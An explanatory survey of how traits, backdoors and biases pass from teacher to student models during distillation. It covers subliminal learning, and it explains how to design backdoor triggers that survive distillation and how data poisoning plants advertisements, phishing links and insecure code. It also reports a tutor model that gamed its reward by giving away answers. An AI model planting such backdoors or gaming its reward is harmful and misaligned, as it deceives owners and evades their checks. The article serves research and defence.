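A student with different starting weights learned nothing useful. Some of the effect returned when the researchers first trained such a student to imitate the untrained teacher. In a version with only three extra outputs, that student reached about 37% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. Two models may therefore not need the same starting weights if one has already learned to behave like the other.

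### Why one small step moves the student towards its teacher

A theorem in the same paper explains why shared starting weights matter. Let teacher and student both start with parameters θ₀. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent on any loss *L_T*, for instance one that falls when the model names owls more often:

θ_T = θ₀ + εd, where d = −∇L_T(θ₀).

The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on inputs of any kind. For a small enough ε, that step also lowers *L_T*, unless the step is perpendicular to *d*.

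The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single output and a squared-error loss. Let *g* be the gradient of the output on some input, which describes how the output changes with each parameter.

1. The teacher's step changes its output on that input by about ε(g·d).
2. The student still has the starting parameters, so this change is exactly the gap between its output and the teacher's.
3. Gradient descent closes the gap by moving the student's parameters along *g*, in proportion to the gap. The student's step is therefore a positive multiple of (g·d)g.
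4. The overlap between this step and the teacher's direction is a positive multiple of (g·d)(g·d), or (g·d)². A square can't be negative.

Since *d* points downhill on the teacher's loss, a small step that overlaps with *d* also lowers that loss. With many inputs, the overlap is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative either. Cloud and colleagues prove the same result for several outputs and for cross-entropy.

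A made-up model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, illustrates this. Its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is *ax₁* + *bx₂*, and both parameters start at zero. The input (−1, 2) stands for the question about owls, and a higher output means more liking for them. One training step on this question moves the teacher's parameters to (−0.1, 0.2), which raises its output for that input from 0 to 0.5.

The student is trained only on the unrelated input (3, 1), for which the teacher's output is now −0.1. A training step of size 0.1 changes the student's parameters by 0.1 × (−0.1) × (3, 1), to (−0.03, −0.01). Its output on the owl question is then 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, slightly higher than before. The output rose even though the teacher's answer to the unrelated question went down and the student's second parameter moved away from the teacher's.

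Suppose instead that the student had started at (−0.2, 0). Its output on the unrelated input would have been −0.6, so it would have had to raise that output to match the teacher's −0.1. Its output on the owl question would have fallen by 0.05. Imitating an untrained teacher would have lowered the owl output by 0.06, so the teacher's preference for owls still contributed +0.01, but the difference in starting points had a larger effect in the opposite direction. In a real network, *g* also depends on the starting point, so even that small contribution could have the wrong sign.

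### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers a single, very small training step on the teacher's full outputs. The students in the experiments took thousands of steps and learned from sampled text that had been filtered. Cloud and colleagues conclude that the effect still occurs despite these differences, but they don't know exactly what it requires. The theorem also gives only the direction of the transfer, not its size, which could be far too small to notice. It doesn't cover a student whose starting weights differ from the teacher's.

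This result applies equally to good and bad teaching, because *L_T* can be any loss. If the teacher's step corrected an error, the student tends to receive a little of the correction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) showed something similar with a useful skill. Researchers trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. So hidden transfer is not in itself a sign of corruption. The paper also studied planted backdoors, which the next section covers.

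### How numbers could carry a trait

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that subliminal learning works through token entanglement. As *Was it owl a dream* explains the idea, a language model has many more possible output tokens than internal dimensions, so it can't adjust every token's probability separately. Making "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated numbers more likely. If the link works in both directions, a student that learns to produce those numbers will also become more likely to produce "owl".

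There is some support for this. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) varied how much a favoured token overlapped with its neighbours in the student's output layer. There was no leakage without overlap, and leakage generally increased as overlap did. But *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that a "link" between an animal and a number can mean at least four things, from the two appearing together to one controlling the other, and that evidence for one of these doesn't establish the rest. Part of the apparent pattern in Qwen models disappeared once the researchers accounted for numbers that take up several tokens.

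Schrodi and colleagues found a more serious difficulty. Students still acquired the trait when they trained only on tokens that were not entangled, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal instead to divergence tokens, the few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. For example, an owl teacher and a cat teacher might agree on most digits of a list and differ on one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when the experimenters left these tokens out of the training loss. This locates the signal but doesn't explain how training on a different digit makes a student prefer owls.

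Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on steering vectors. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's behaviour in a certain direction when added to the activations. The researchers found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a single steering vector. They computed that vector by averaging the difference between the activations with the instruction and with a neutral one.

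The vector has visible effects, such as praise for cats, and side effects, such as changes in which digits come next. A student trained on those digits can reproduce the side effects by learning the same vector, which also makes it praise cats.

Students trained on a teacher's numbers acquired almost none of the trait when the vector was removed from the teacher, even though the instruction stayed in place. They did acquire it when the vector was added to a teacher that had no instruction. The students had learned a similar vector, and undoing their change along it removed more than half of the preference they had acquired.

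The account also helps to explain why some preferences don't pass to students and why transfer fails across base models. In Qwen, the vectors for four of 16 animals couldn't make an untrained model favour those animals, and none of the four preferences passed to a student. A vector from one model helped to predict that model's own number lists, but not reliably those of another model. Students even learned random vectors from their teachers, without any recognisable change of preference.

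The signal in each example is weak. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering the vector from very noisy measurements, which would explain why published demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples.

Another result from 2026 fits this account less well. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students of steered teachers imitate the steering vector, whereas students of instructed teachers do not. Blank and colleagues found a matching vector in both groups of students. Until someone reconciles the two findings, the explanation is better supported for steered teachers than for instructed ones.

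In the same study, researchers added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. Transfer became 2.7 times as strong in Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, and 1.8 times as strong in Llama, from Meta, even though one might expect noise to hide a faint signal. The researchers conclude that structures in the weights with no meaning of their own are crucial to transfer. This agrees with the theorem, which requires the student to share the teacher's starting weights but doesn't require the data to be related to the trait.

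### A fragile effect

Small changes in training can make subliminal learning disappear. Most experiments on open-weight models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, strongest at middle ranks, and weak again at high ranks. Transfer of a preference for cats peaked at rank 8 and for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never transferred. When they trained all the weights, the effect vanished.

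They suggest that at some ranks the student has too little freedom to learn the teacher's digits alone, so it learns a solution that also includes the preference. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning in their language models only with low-rank training. They also found that it required an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. With plain gradient descent, a few very large gradients swamped the faint signal.

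The test must also resemble the training to reveal an inherited preference. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher that loved wolves, using Qwen's usual system prompt (the standing text that precedes a conversation). The student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the same prompt but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model. Most of the preference disappeared when the researchers switched off the LoRA addition at just the word "Qwen" in the prompt. A student that trained and answered under a ChatGPT system prompt named wolves up to 98% of the time.

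Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, which seems right for the open-weight language models they tested but too broad as a general claim. The digit classifier showed the effect without LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues trained their GPT students through an OpenAI service that doesn't disclose its full procedure. The effect's fragility also limits the danger less than it might seem, because LoRA is very common and a model's owner could create the right conditions by accident.

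### Transfer to related traits

Not every trait passes from teacher to student. In an online discussion of *Subliminal Learning*, one of the researchers said the team had failed to transmit a tendency to seek wealth. The researcher added that a student of an owl-loving teacher might also come to like other birds more.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, studied this kind of spillover systematically. They used groups of 30 traits, such as favourite colours, cities or animals. For a teacher with trait *z*, they measured how much the student's probability of giving answer *z′* had changed:

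SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [P_after(z′) / P_before(z′)].

A rise from 1% to 2% counts the same as a rise from 20% to 40%, so the measure shows how much training amplified a preference, not how strong the student's preference is afterward.

A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald" in its student. In 75.3% of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 56.4%, at least one of the answers that gained more came from the same family, such as another shade of green. Zhao and Zhong also found this pattern in the students' final probabilities, in several model families, and with data other than numbers, including code and solutions to mathematics problems.

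They also used the spillover to compare explanations, by checking how well different measures predicted the whole pattern of transfer in students trained on number lists. A measure based on the teacher's steering vector did best, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.80 for four families of traits. The similarity between two teachers' number preferences gave correlations between 0.28 and 0.63, and a measure based on the most entangled numbers gave correlations between −0.13 and 0.06. These results favour the steering vector over entanglement as an explanation, though it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

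Early in training, related traits tended to rise together, and the effects of different teachers became more distinct later. A student whose training stops early may therefore have picked up a general liking for green but not a specific one for emerald. An owner who asked it only about emerald could easily conclude that the teacher had passed on nothing.

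## Can a deliberately planted behaviour survive distillation?

Subliminal learning can happen without anyone intending it. A saboteur who wants to plant a particular behaviour in other people's students has a harder task, because the behaviour must stay hidden in the teacher and still reach students the saboteur doesn't train. Suppose someone publishes a capable language model with a backdoor. A company downloads it, uses it to teach a student on data the company chose, and deploys the student. Will the student have the backdoor too?

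### Why a backdoor often fails to pass

A student that only imitates its teacher learns nothing from it beyond the teacher's outputs on the distillation data. Suppose a clean teacher and a backdoored one give exactly the same probabilities on every input without the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in the distillation data, both supply identical training material, and two students with the same starting weights and training procedure will be identical. A backdoor can therefore pass to a student through trigger-free data only if it changes the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs at least slightly.

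In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six existing backdoors, using backdoored versions of Llama 2 as teachers. Each backdoor made the teacher comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The students, clean Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, learned from the teachers' probabilities on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The researchers then gave both 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger.

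When the trigger was present, the teachers complied with 10% to 93% of the requests and the students with 0.7% to 5.7%. The trigger did not raise compliance in three of the six students, and it added at most 3 percentage points in the others. These backdoors used rare triggers, such as a made-up word, so that nobody would activate them by accident. The triggers were therefore almost absent from Alpaca, and the students had little or nothing to learn the backdoors from.

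### When a backdoor does pass

De Muri and colleagues then built backdoors intended to survive distillation. The backdoors transferred when the trigger combined several words that were each common in the student's training data but seldom occurred together. The full trigger almost never came up, so the teacher's responses looked normal. But each word on its own slightly raised the teacher's probability of the planted behaviour, and a student trained on those probabilities learned from this small increase many times. To choose such words, the attacker has to anticipate roughly what data the owner will use.

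To check this explanation, the researchers removed every Alpaca example that contained any of the trigger words, then put the examples back in stages. The more they put back, the more strongly the backdoor transferred. Most of the effect came from examples with just one of the words, probably because there were so many such examples.

The main experiment used a Llama 3.1 teacher with 8 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 student with 3 billion. One backdoor made the teacher comply with harmful requests, and another made it answer in French. When the trigger was present, the first backdoor worked on the teacher 99% of the time and the second 92%. The table shows how often each backdoor worked on the students when the attacker had prepared for Alpaca.

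| Student's training data | Complied, no trigger | Complied, trigger | French, no trigger | French, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.9% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Real conversations | 2.2% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 13.4% |
| Code | 2.3% | 8.9% | 1.9% | 50.2% |
| Mathematics | 15.8% | 24.0% | 0.2% | 10.6% |

Both backdoors had some effect even on data the attacker had not prepared for. The trigger made backdoored students comply with more harmful requests than they otherwise would, but no more than students of a clean teacher, which complied with about 9% after training on conversations or code. The French results are easier to interpret because students of a clean teacher almost never answered in French. When the attacker prepared for several data sets at once, the highest rate of harmful compliance was 59.9%.

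The French backdoor also passed from one Qwen model to another (49.7%) and from Llama 2 to a Mistral model (68.6%). The other backdoor did more general damage in these students. The Qwen student complied with 45% of harmful requests without any trigger, which an owner would notice in a basic safety test, and the Mistral student complied with about 21% with or without the trigger.

The owner's training settings also matter. With the same teacher and Alpaca, the student's compliance under the trigger ranged from 11% to 79% depending on the settings. The highest compliance came with a drop in general knowledge, from 60% to 38% on MMLU. But one student trained with LoRA reached 48% compliance and still scored 58% on MMLU, so poor general performance won't always reveal the backdoor.

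### The same question for image classifiers

A student may respond to a trigger without having inherited a backdoor. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, point out that earlier attacks on the distillation of image classifiers used patterns strong enough to fool a classifier with no backdoor. A student may misclassify an image with such a pattern because most classifiers would.

They therefore worked with weak triggers, which hardly affect a clean classifier:

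P(target class | image with trigger) ≤ p₀ + ε.

Here *p₀* is how often the clean classifier outputs the attacker's target class when there is no trigger, and ε is a small allowance, such as 0.1. Wang and Zhao report that backdoors with weak, nearly invisible triggers still transferred to students of various designs at high rates. The attacker did not need to know the student's design or the owner's images, as long as the attacker's own images were of a similar kind.

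Their explanation resembles the one for language models. They suppose that when a teacher learns its task and its backdoor together, the two become largely separate, so its outputs on clean images carry almost no trace of the backdoor. On this account, gently adding the backdoor to an already trained classifier links the two, so those outputs carry a trace that the student learns.

### Knowledge and backdoors through the same channels

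*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared how knowledge and backdoors transfer within the same experimental design. The teachers were a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4B-class Gemma model. Each taught two students, one its own size and one smaller.

The researchers gave separate copies of the teachers three different things to pass on. Some copies trained on science questions from ARC-Challenge, and their students were tested on other questions from the same collection, so any gain was a useful ability. Others trained on very hard science questions from GPQA, including the ones in the students' test, so passing on those answers would only inflate the students' scores. The remaining copies had a backdoor that made them refuse harmless requests.

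The students then learned from about 3,000 of the teacher's responses, which were either number lists or answers to general questions. They received either the text alone or the text with the teacher's probabilities. This material contained no exam questions or examples of the backdoor. The table gives averages over the four students for a trigger made of common words.

| Measure | Before distillation | Number lists, text | Number lists, probabilities | General answers, text | General answers, probabilities |
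|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 72.7% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| GPQA accuracy | 26.3% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Refusals with the trigger | 0.8% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

Exam knowledge seems to pass through every channel, but the backdoor needs probabilities and, for a strong effect, general answers. The Gemma student that was the same size as the teacher refused 85.5% of requests containing the trigger after learning from probabilities, and 1.5% after learning from text.

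The evidence that the backdoor survived distillation is much stronger than the evidence that knowledge did. GPQA questions have four options each, so guessing would score 25%, and the students started close to that. The test has 198 questions, so a gain of 3 points is about six questions. In a control with the smallest student, number lists from a teacher that had never trained on GPQA also raised the score by 2 points. The difference from this control is three questions for text and two for probabilities.

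The ARC result is more convincing for the same student. Its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.3% when it learned from the trained teacher's number lists, and fell to 47.4% when it learned from a clean teacher's. The Gemma students hardly improved on ARC. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that these students were already too good to gain much, but the smaller one started at 77.8% and had plenty of room to improve. A simpler explanation is that the Gemma teacher scored slightly lower after its ARC training than before, so it had no new ability to pass on. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

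The backdoor needs probabilities because small changes in the teacher's behaviour rarely show up in its text. Suppose one common word from the trigger raises the teacher's chance of refusing from 0.01% to 0.1% (invented numbers). Even if all 3,000 prompts contained that word, the text would include only about three refusals, while the probabilities would show the tenfold increase in every example. Far more text could in principle convey the same information, so distilling from text lowers the risk without removing it.

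Rare triggers can pass to a student more readily than the Llama 2 tests suggested. The made-up word "BadMagic" did not carry over as a trigger in those tests, but here the larger Gemma student refused 41.5% of requests containing it after learning from the teacher's probabilities on general answers, up from 4.0% before distillation. That student may have learned to refuse requests containing any word that looks out of place, which tests with other odd words could settle. Some of the larger Qwen student's refusals fit this explanation. When asked for an "SQL BadMagic query", it objected that BadMagic was not valid SQL, which an owner would probably mistake for a sensible check of the request.

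### Biases that need no trigger

If a planted behaviour appears in the teacher's ordinary responses, the student can copy it from the text, so its transfer doesn't depend on faint differences in probability. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, studied an attacker who doesn't control the teacher but can add a few examples to its training data, for instance as one of many contractors writing them. The examples were otherwise useful answers containing advertisements for an invented company, Gibble.

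The teacher, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 examples. A student with 2 billion parameters then trained on the text of 5,000 of the teacher's responses. Without the planted examples, neither model ever mentioned Gibble.

| Planted examples | Where the researchers tested | Teacher advertised | Student advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, across many tasks | Tasks in the student's training | 69.2% | 73.6% |
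| 50, across many tasks | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| 25, on summaries of product reviews | Summaries of product reviews | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25, on summaries of product reviews | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |

The student advertised more than its teacher. The increases on familiar tasks are small compared with the variation between runs, but Chaudhari and colleagues found an increase in every other pair of models they tried, including pairs from different families. With a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student, the advertising rate on product reviews rose from 55.6% to 74.6%. Five other planted biases, such as phishing links and insecure code, also grew stronger.

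The sixfold rise on new tasks is too large to be chance. It probably happened because only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples contained advertisements, compared with roughly 3,500 of the student's 5,000, so the student learned to mention Gibble as a normal part of answering. Training the student on the teacher's probabilities as well as its text raised the rates by no more than 4 percentage points, so an owner who switches to text alone to protect against backdoors gains very little protection against this kind of bias.

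A planted attitude can pass between unrelated models even when it is less obvious than an advertisement. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to transfer favourable feelings about New York City, Catholicism or Stalin from one model family to another. Number lists had not reliably transferred an animal preference between families.

### Planting a trait by choosing examples

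A saboteur can also plant a trait without writing anything, by choosing which existing examples the student sees. The preference pairs that made students more sycophantic, described earlier, came from a method called logit-linear selection. Aden-Ali and colleagues base it on a regularity in how language models assign probabilities:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩.

Here *s* is a standing instruction, *p* a prompt and *r* a response. φ and ψ turn them into lists of about 10,000 numbers, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Adding an instruction such as "You really love owls" changes the list from φ by a fixed amount, *v* = φ(s) − φ(no instruction).

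For a pair with a preferred response *r⁺* and a rejected one *r⁻*, the selector computes

w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)].

This score measures how much the instruction strengthens the existing preference. Under the approximation above, it equals ⟨v, ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)⟩, which is how far training on the pair would push a student in the direction of the instruction.

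Most pairs have nothing to do with owls, yet few score exactly zero. Suppose the scores of 100,000 pairs follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The scores of 10,000 random pairs would typically add up to about 10, positive or negative, while those of the 10,000 highest-scoring pairs would add up to about 1,750. Training on the selected pairs therefore pushes a student strongly towards loving owls, even though each pair contributes almost nothing.

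*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes experiments that kept the highest-scoring tenth of a general preference data set. When planting a favourite animal, the researchers removed every example that mentioned it, but one student, asked about household budgeting, still warned of "the elephant in the bushes". Other students answered in a foreign language after training only on English, or gave misaligned answers because the instruction used to select their data had described an evil ruler.

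The theory would also explain why selected pairs can affect students of a different kind from the model used to select them, if different models represent prompts and responses in similar ways. The theory applies equally to a helpful instruction, and Shetty lists choosing training data as a potential use of the method.

### What ordinary tests miss

Biases in a teacher's everyday responses transfer most readily, since they pass through plain text and between model families. Traits planted by selection can also cross between families, but only if the saboteur controls which examples the student sees. Backdoors have transferred least reliably, and in every strong case the student learned from the teacher's output probabilities. They are also the hardest for an owner to notice, because they have no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

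Measuring a model's accuracy on normal questions is not a reliable way to detect any of these behaviours. Chaudhari and colleagues found similar MMLU scores in models with and without the planted advertisements. The Llama 3.1 teachers with backdoors scored 65% or 66% on MMLU, against 68% for the clean model. Those with the harmful-request backdoor lost 8 to 10 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But an owner would need a clean copy to notice the drop, and even then it wouldn't show that a backdoor was the cause.

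A corrupted student could even score better than a clean one on an ordinary safety test. After distillation on Alpaca, the student with the harmful-request backdoor complied with 1.9% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent, while a student of a clean teacher complied with about 10%. The attacker had trained the teacher to refuse firmly whenever the trigger was absent, and the student learned to do the same.

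Knowing the trigger doesn't guarantee that an owner will find the behaviour either. Mansurov and colleagues trained their teachers to refuse with one fixed sentence, and first searched the students' answers for that sentence. They did not find it in any student's answers, even those of the student that refused 85.5% of the time, because the students had learned to refuse with different wording.

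## What reasons does a teacher have to help or to corrupt?

The same calculation can correct a student or corrupt it, depending on the teacher's payoff, which is what the teacher stands to gain or lose. A domain expert hired to fix a company's poor model gains if the model improves, because the fee and any further work depend on it. A malware author who submits files to a threat-intelligence platform gains if the student lets the author's programs through.

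Developers can use reinforcement learning to give a language model something that works like an incentive. A program gives each of the model's outputs a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common.

### Rewarding a teacher for its student's progress

The obvious way to align a teacher with the student's owner is to reward the teacher when the student improves. In *WST* (2025), the teacher is a language model that writes instructions to accompany each question. A program compares the student's score when it has the instructions with its average score over ten attempts without them. The teacher's reward is positive only if the student did better with the instructions.

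Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, applied the idea to a teacher that writes training data. Developers usually reward a model for solving problems and then train students on its reasoning, although a good solver may explain badly. Cetin and colleagues gave their teacher each problem together with its solution, so it only had to write an explanation connecting the two. Its reward was

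reward = understanding − λ · surprise.

Understanding measures the probability the student assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. Surprise measures how far the explanation's wording departs from what the student would predict from the question alone. The weight λ sets how much surprise counts.

Without the penalty for surprise, the teacher could earn a high reward by stating the solution. Suppose the answer is 12 and the whole explanation is "It is 12". The student then gives the solution a probability close to 1, but has learned nothing it could use on another problem. If a student that had seen only the question would have given "12" a probability of 1 in 1,000 at that point, the surprise for that token is ln(1,000), or about 6.9. An explanation that reaches 12 in small steps has no token this surprising.

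The teacher had 7 billion parameters. A student of the same size averaged 39.2% on three mathematics and science tests before training and 49.5% after training on about 17,000 of the teacher's explanations. It averaged 46.6% when trained instead on reasoning about the same problems by DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times as large as the teacher. A student with 32 billion parameters rose from 53.2% to 73.2% with the teacher's explanations and to 71.5% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. That 1.7-point difference is small, and on one of the three tests the two results differ by a single problem.

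This reward doesn't measure learning directly, because the student only reads each explanation without training on it. To check whether the reward predicts learning, the researchers sorted explanations by reward into 16 sets and trained a separate student on each. Students trained on higher-reward sets tended to do better, with a correlation of about 0.89.

*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) is a more recent attempt to fit the teacher to the student. The teacher receives the student's unfinished reasoning and earns a reward for continuing it to a correct answer. This trains the teacher to build on the student's reasoning, but the reward still depends on the teacher's answer, not on what the student learns.

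### When the teacher knows the test

A reward for improvement works only as well as the test that measures the improvement. In an invented example, a supplier labels 100,000 files, careful work costs $1 per file, and the owner pays according to the accuracy of 500 of the labels. If the supplier doesn't know which 500 will count, it has to label all 100,000 carefully to be sure of full payment. If it does know, it can spend $500 labeling those files carefully, guess the rest, and earn the same payment.

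Language models that learn to tutor have the same problem. TutorRL, for example, was rewarded when a simulated student solved the problem they had just discussed, while the student could still see what the tutor had said. The easiest way to earn that reward is to state the answer. TutorRL's training included a penalty for doing so, but *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) found that the tutor still gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues.

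Macina and colleagues changed the test. Their student gets a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story, and sees only its own side of the conversation. They measure its progress as

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before),

so a student that goes from 40% to 55% has a gain of 0.25. (If the student gets worse, they use the plain difference.)

The tutor kept giving away the solution even though doing so no longer helped it. A 4-billion-parameter tutor trained with this test alone gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, and its student's gain was 0.23. The researchers then added a fixed penalty whenever a judge model found that the tutor had given away the solution or said something false. This cut the rate to 31%, with a gain of 0.25. Giving away the solution had made almost no difference to the gain, so training gave the tutor no reason to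 stop until the penalty was added. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

Training also made the largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, stop asking students to work independently. This habit helps students over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one, so the test could not measure the benefit.

### When does tampering pay?

Penalties matter more when a teacher has something to gain from corruption. Suppose a contractor gains 100 from tampering that goes unseen, and loses 400 in fees and future work if the owner discovers it. If *p* is the chance of discovery, the average payoff from tampering is

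(1 − p) × 100 − p × 400 = 100 − 500p.

This is positive only when *p*, the chance of discovery, is below 0.2, so a contractor who cares only about the average will tamper below that threshold and otherwise stay honest. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

| Teacher (invented figures) | Gain if unseen | Loss if caught | Tampering pays when the chance of discovery is below |
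|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor above | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| A contractor with a larger business to lose | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| A criminal with a large prize in view | 10,000 | 400 | 96% |
| An anonymous uploader | 100 | 0 | 100% |

A heavy penalty can make up for a low chance of discovery, but only if the owner can impose it. Someone who uploads files anonymously can open another account and try again.

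The owner also needs to be able to recognise tampering. If 2.5% of a contractor's responses are obviously corrupt, checking nine at random gives the owner a 20.4% chance of finding at least one, which is just enough to deter the contractor. If the owner recognises only one corrupt response in twenty, they have to check about 180 for the same chance. If no single response looks wrong, as when traits are hidden in lists of numbers, reading more responses will not deter the contractor.

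False accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose an honest contractor has a 2% chance of losing the 400 because of an innocent mistake. He then loses 8 on average by being honest, so tampering is more profitable than honesty until the chance of discovery reaches 21.6%, instead of 20%. Raising the penalty to 4,000 would lower that threshold to about 4.4%, but honest contractors would then lose 80 on average and might refuse the work.

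An owner who trusts the contractor has little reason to keep paying for inspections, but tampering becomes profitable again if inspections stop. Suppose an inspection costs 10, always finds tampering, and prevents the 1,000 in damage it would cause. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the owner inspects 20% of deliveries at random and the contractor tampers with 1%. Raising the penalty from 400 to 1,900 would let the owner inspect only 5%, but the contractor would still tamper with 1%, because that rate depends on the owner's costs. The owner does better by committing in advance to inspect slightly more than 20%. This makes tampering unprofitable, and the owner spends about 2 per delivery on average instead of losing 10.

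### Providers that spoil their own outputs

A company that sells access to a model may not want it to be a teacher, because a competitor can collect its answers and train a rival student on them. The company can respond with antidistillation, which means altering the model's outputs so that students trained on them without permission learn badly. The company then profits from corrupting the student, as long as paying customers still get good answers.

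*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) proposes that a defence is worthwhile only if it lowers the student's accuracy by more than it lowers the accuracy of the provider's own model. If both lose the same number of percentage points, the provider could have got the same result by selling a worse model.

They adapted a method called antidistillation sampling, which other researchers had designed for language models, to image classifiers. The provider keeps a small model of its own to stand in for the unknown student. It makes two copies of this stand-in, one with weights shifted slightly in the direction that makes it a worse imitation of the teacher, and one shifted the opposite way. If the worse copy gives an answer a higher probability than the better copy does, then teaching that answer would probably harm a student. The provider raises the probability of such answers:

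served(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(λΔ(y)), where Δ(y) = [log p₊(y) − log p₋(y)] / 2ε.

Here *p* is the teacher's true probability for answer *y*, *p₊* and *p₋* are the probabilities from the worse and better copies, ε is the size of the shift, and λ is the strength of the defence.

For the adware file from an earlier section, suppose Δ is 0 for adware, −1 for spyware and 2 for clean. The first row gives the teacher's true probabilities.

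| Strength | Adware | Spyware | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (no defence) | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| λ = 1 | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| λ = 2 | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| λ = 2, capped to keep the top answer | 49% | 5% | 46% |

At a strength of 1, customers who look only at the top answer notice nothing, but a student learns that this adware resembles clean software. At a strength of 2, customers also get the wrong answer.

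In Ullah and Khojasteh's experiments, the uncapped method reduced the provider's accuracy more than the student's. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the student lost 5.9 points of accuracy at one moderate strength and the provider lost 12.2. They therefore limited the strength separately for each image so that the top answer never changed, as in the last row of the table above. This leaves the provider's accuracy unchanged.

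| Images | Points the student lost with the cap | Points the provider lost with the cap | Points the provider would lose to do equal damage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.6 | 0 | 32.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.4 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 13.3 | 0 | 22.2 |

Customers pay for more than accuracy, however. A firm that sends doubtful files to an analyst would find the adware file far more doubtful than the teacher judged it to be. A student's owner can also easily avoid the damage by discarding the probabilities and training on the top answers. On CIFAR-10, a student trained this way was 29.7 points more accurate than one trained on the spoiled probabilities.

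### Wrong answers and misleading styles

Most providers of language models sell text, so to defend against distillation they have to spoil the text itself. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested several ways of doing this, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter one as the student. The student trained on answers to 10,000 prompts. In the poisoning tests, the provider replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. Another defence removed the reasoning and left only the final answer.

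On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the student scored 67.8% without any defence and the teacher scored 78.4%. The table applies the break-even standard to both models' losses on this test.

| Defence | Points the student lost | Points the provider lost | Student's loss for each point the provider lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong answers | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 15% wrong answers | 2.2 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
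| 30% wrong answers | 1.2 | 18.4 | 0.07 |
| No reasoning | 36.4 | 65.8 | 0.55 |

None of these has benefits that equal its drawbacks. A loss of 1.2 points is six problems, which could be chance. Wrong answers did more harm to the student's conversation, lowering its score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 at the highest poison rate, though the judge was the same model the student had started from. Only removing the reasoning badly damaged the student's mathematics, and that also ruined the teacher's answers for everyone else.

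The comparison changes if the provider spoils answers only for users it suspects of distillation. If it gave suspects wrong answers 30% of the time and wrongly suspected one honest customer in a thousand, honest customers' average accuracy in mathematics would fall by about 0.02 points instead of 18.4. The honest customers it wrongly suspected would still lose the full 18.4 points.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a defence for this situation. When a detector flags a user, steering vectors push the teacher to write in one of four styles, which are rambling notes, digressions, false starts and heavy jargon. Most of the teacher's final answers remain correct. Students trained on the altered responses lost roughly 6% to 12% of their accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. One small student lost up to 32% when trained on digressions alone.

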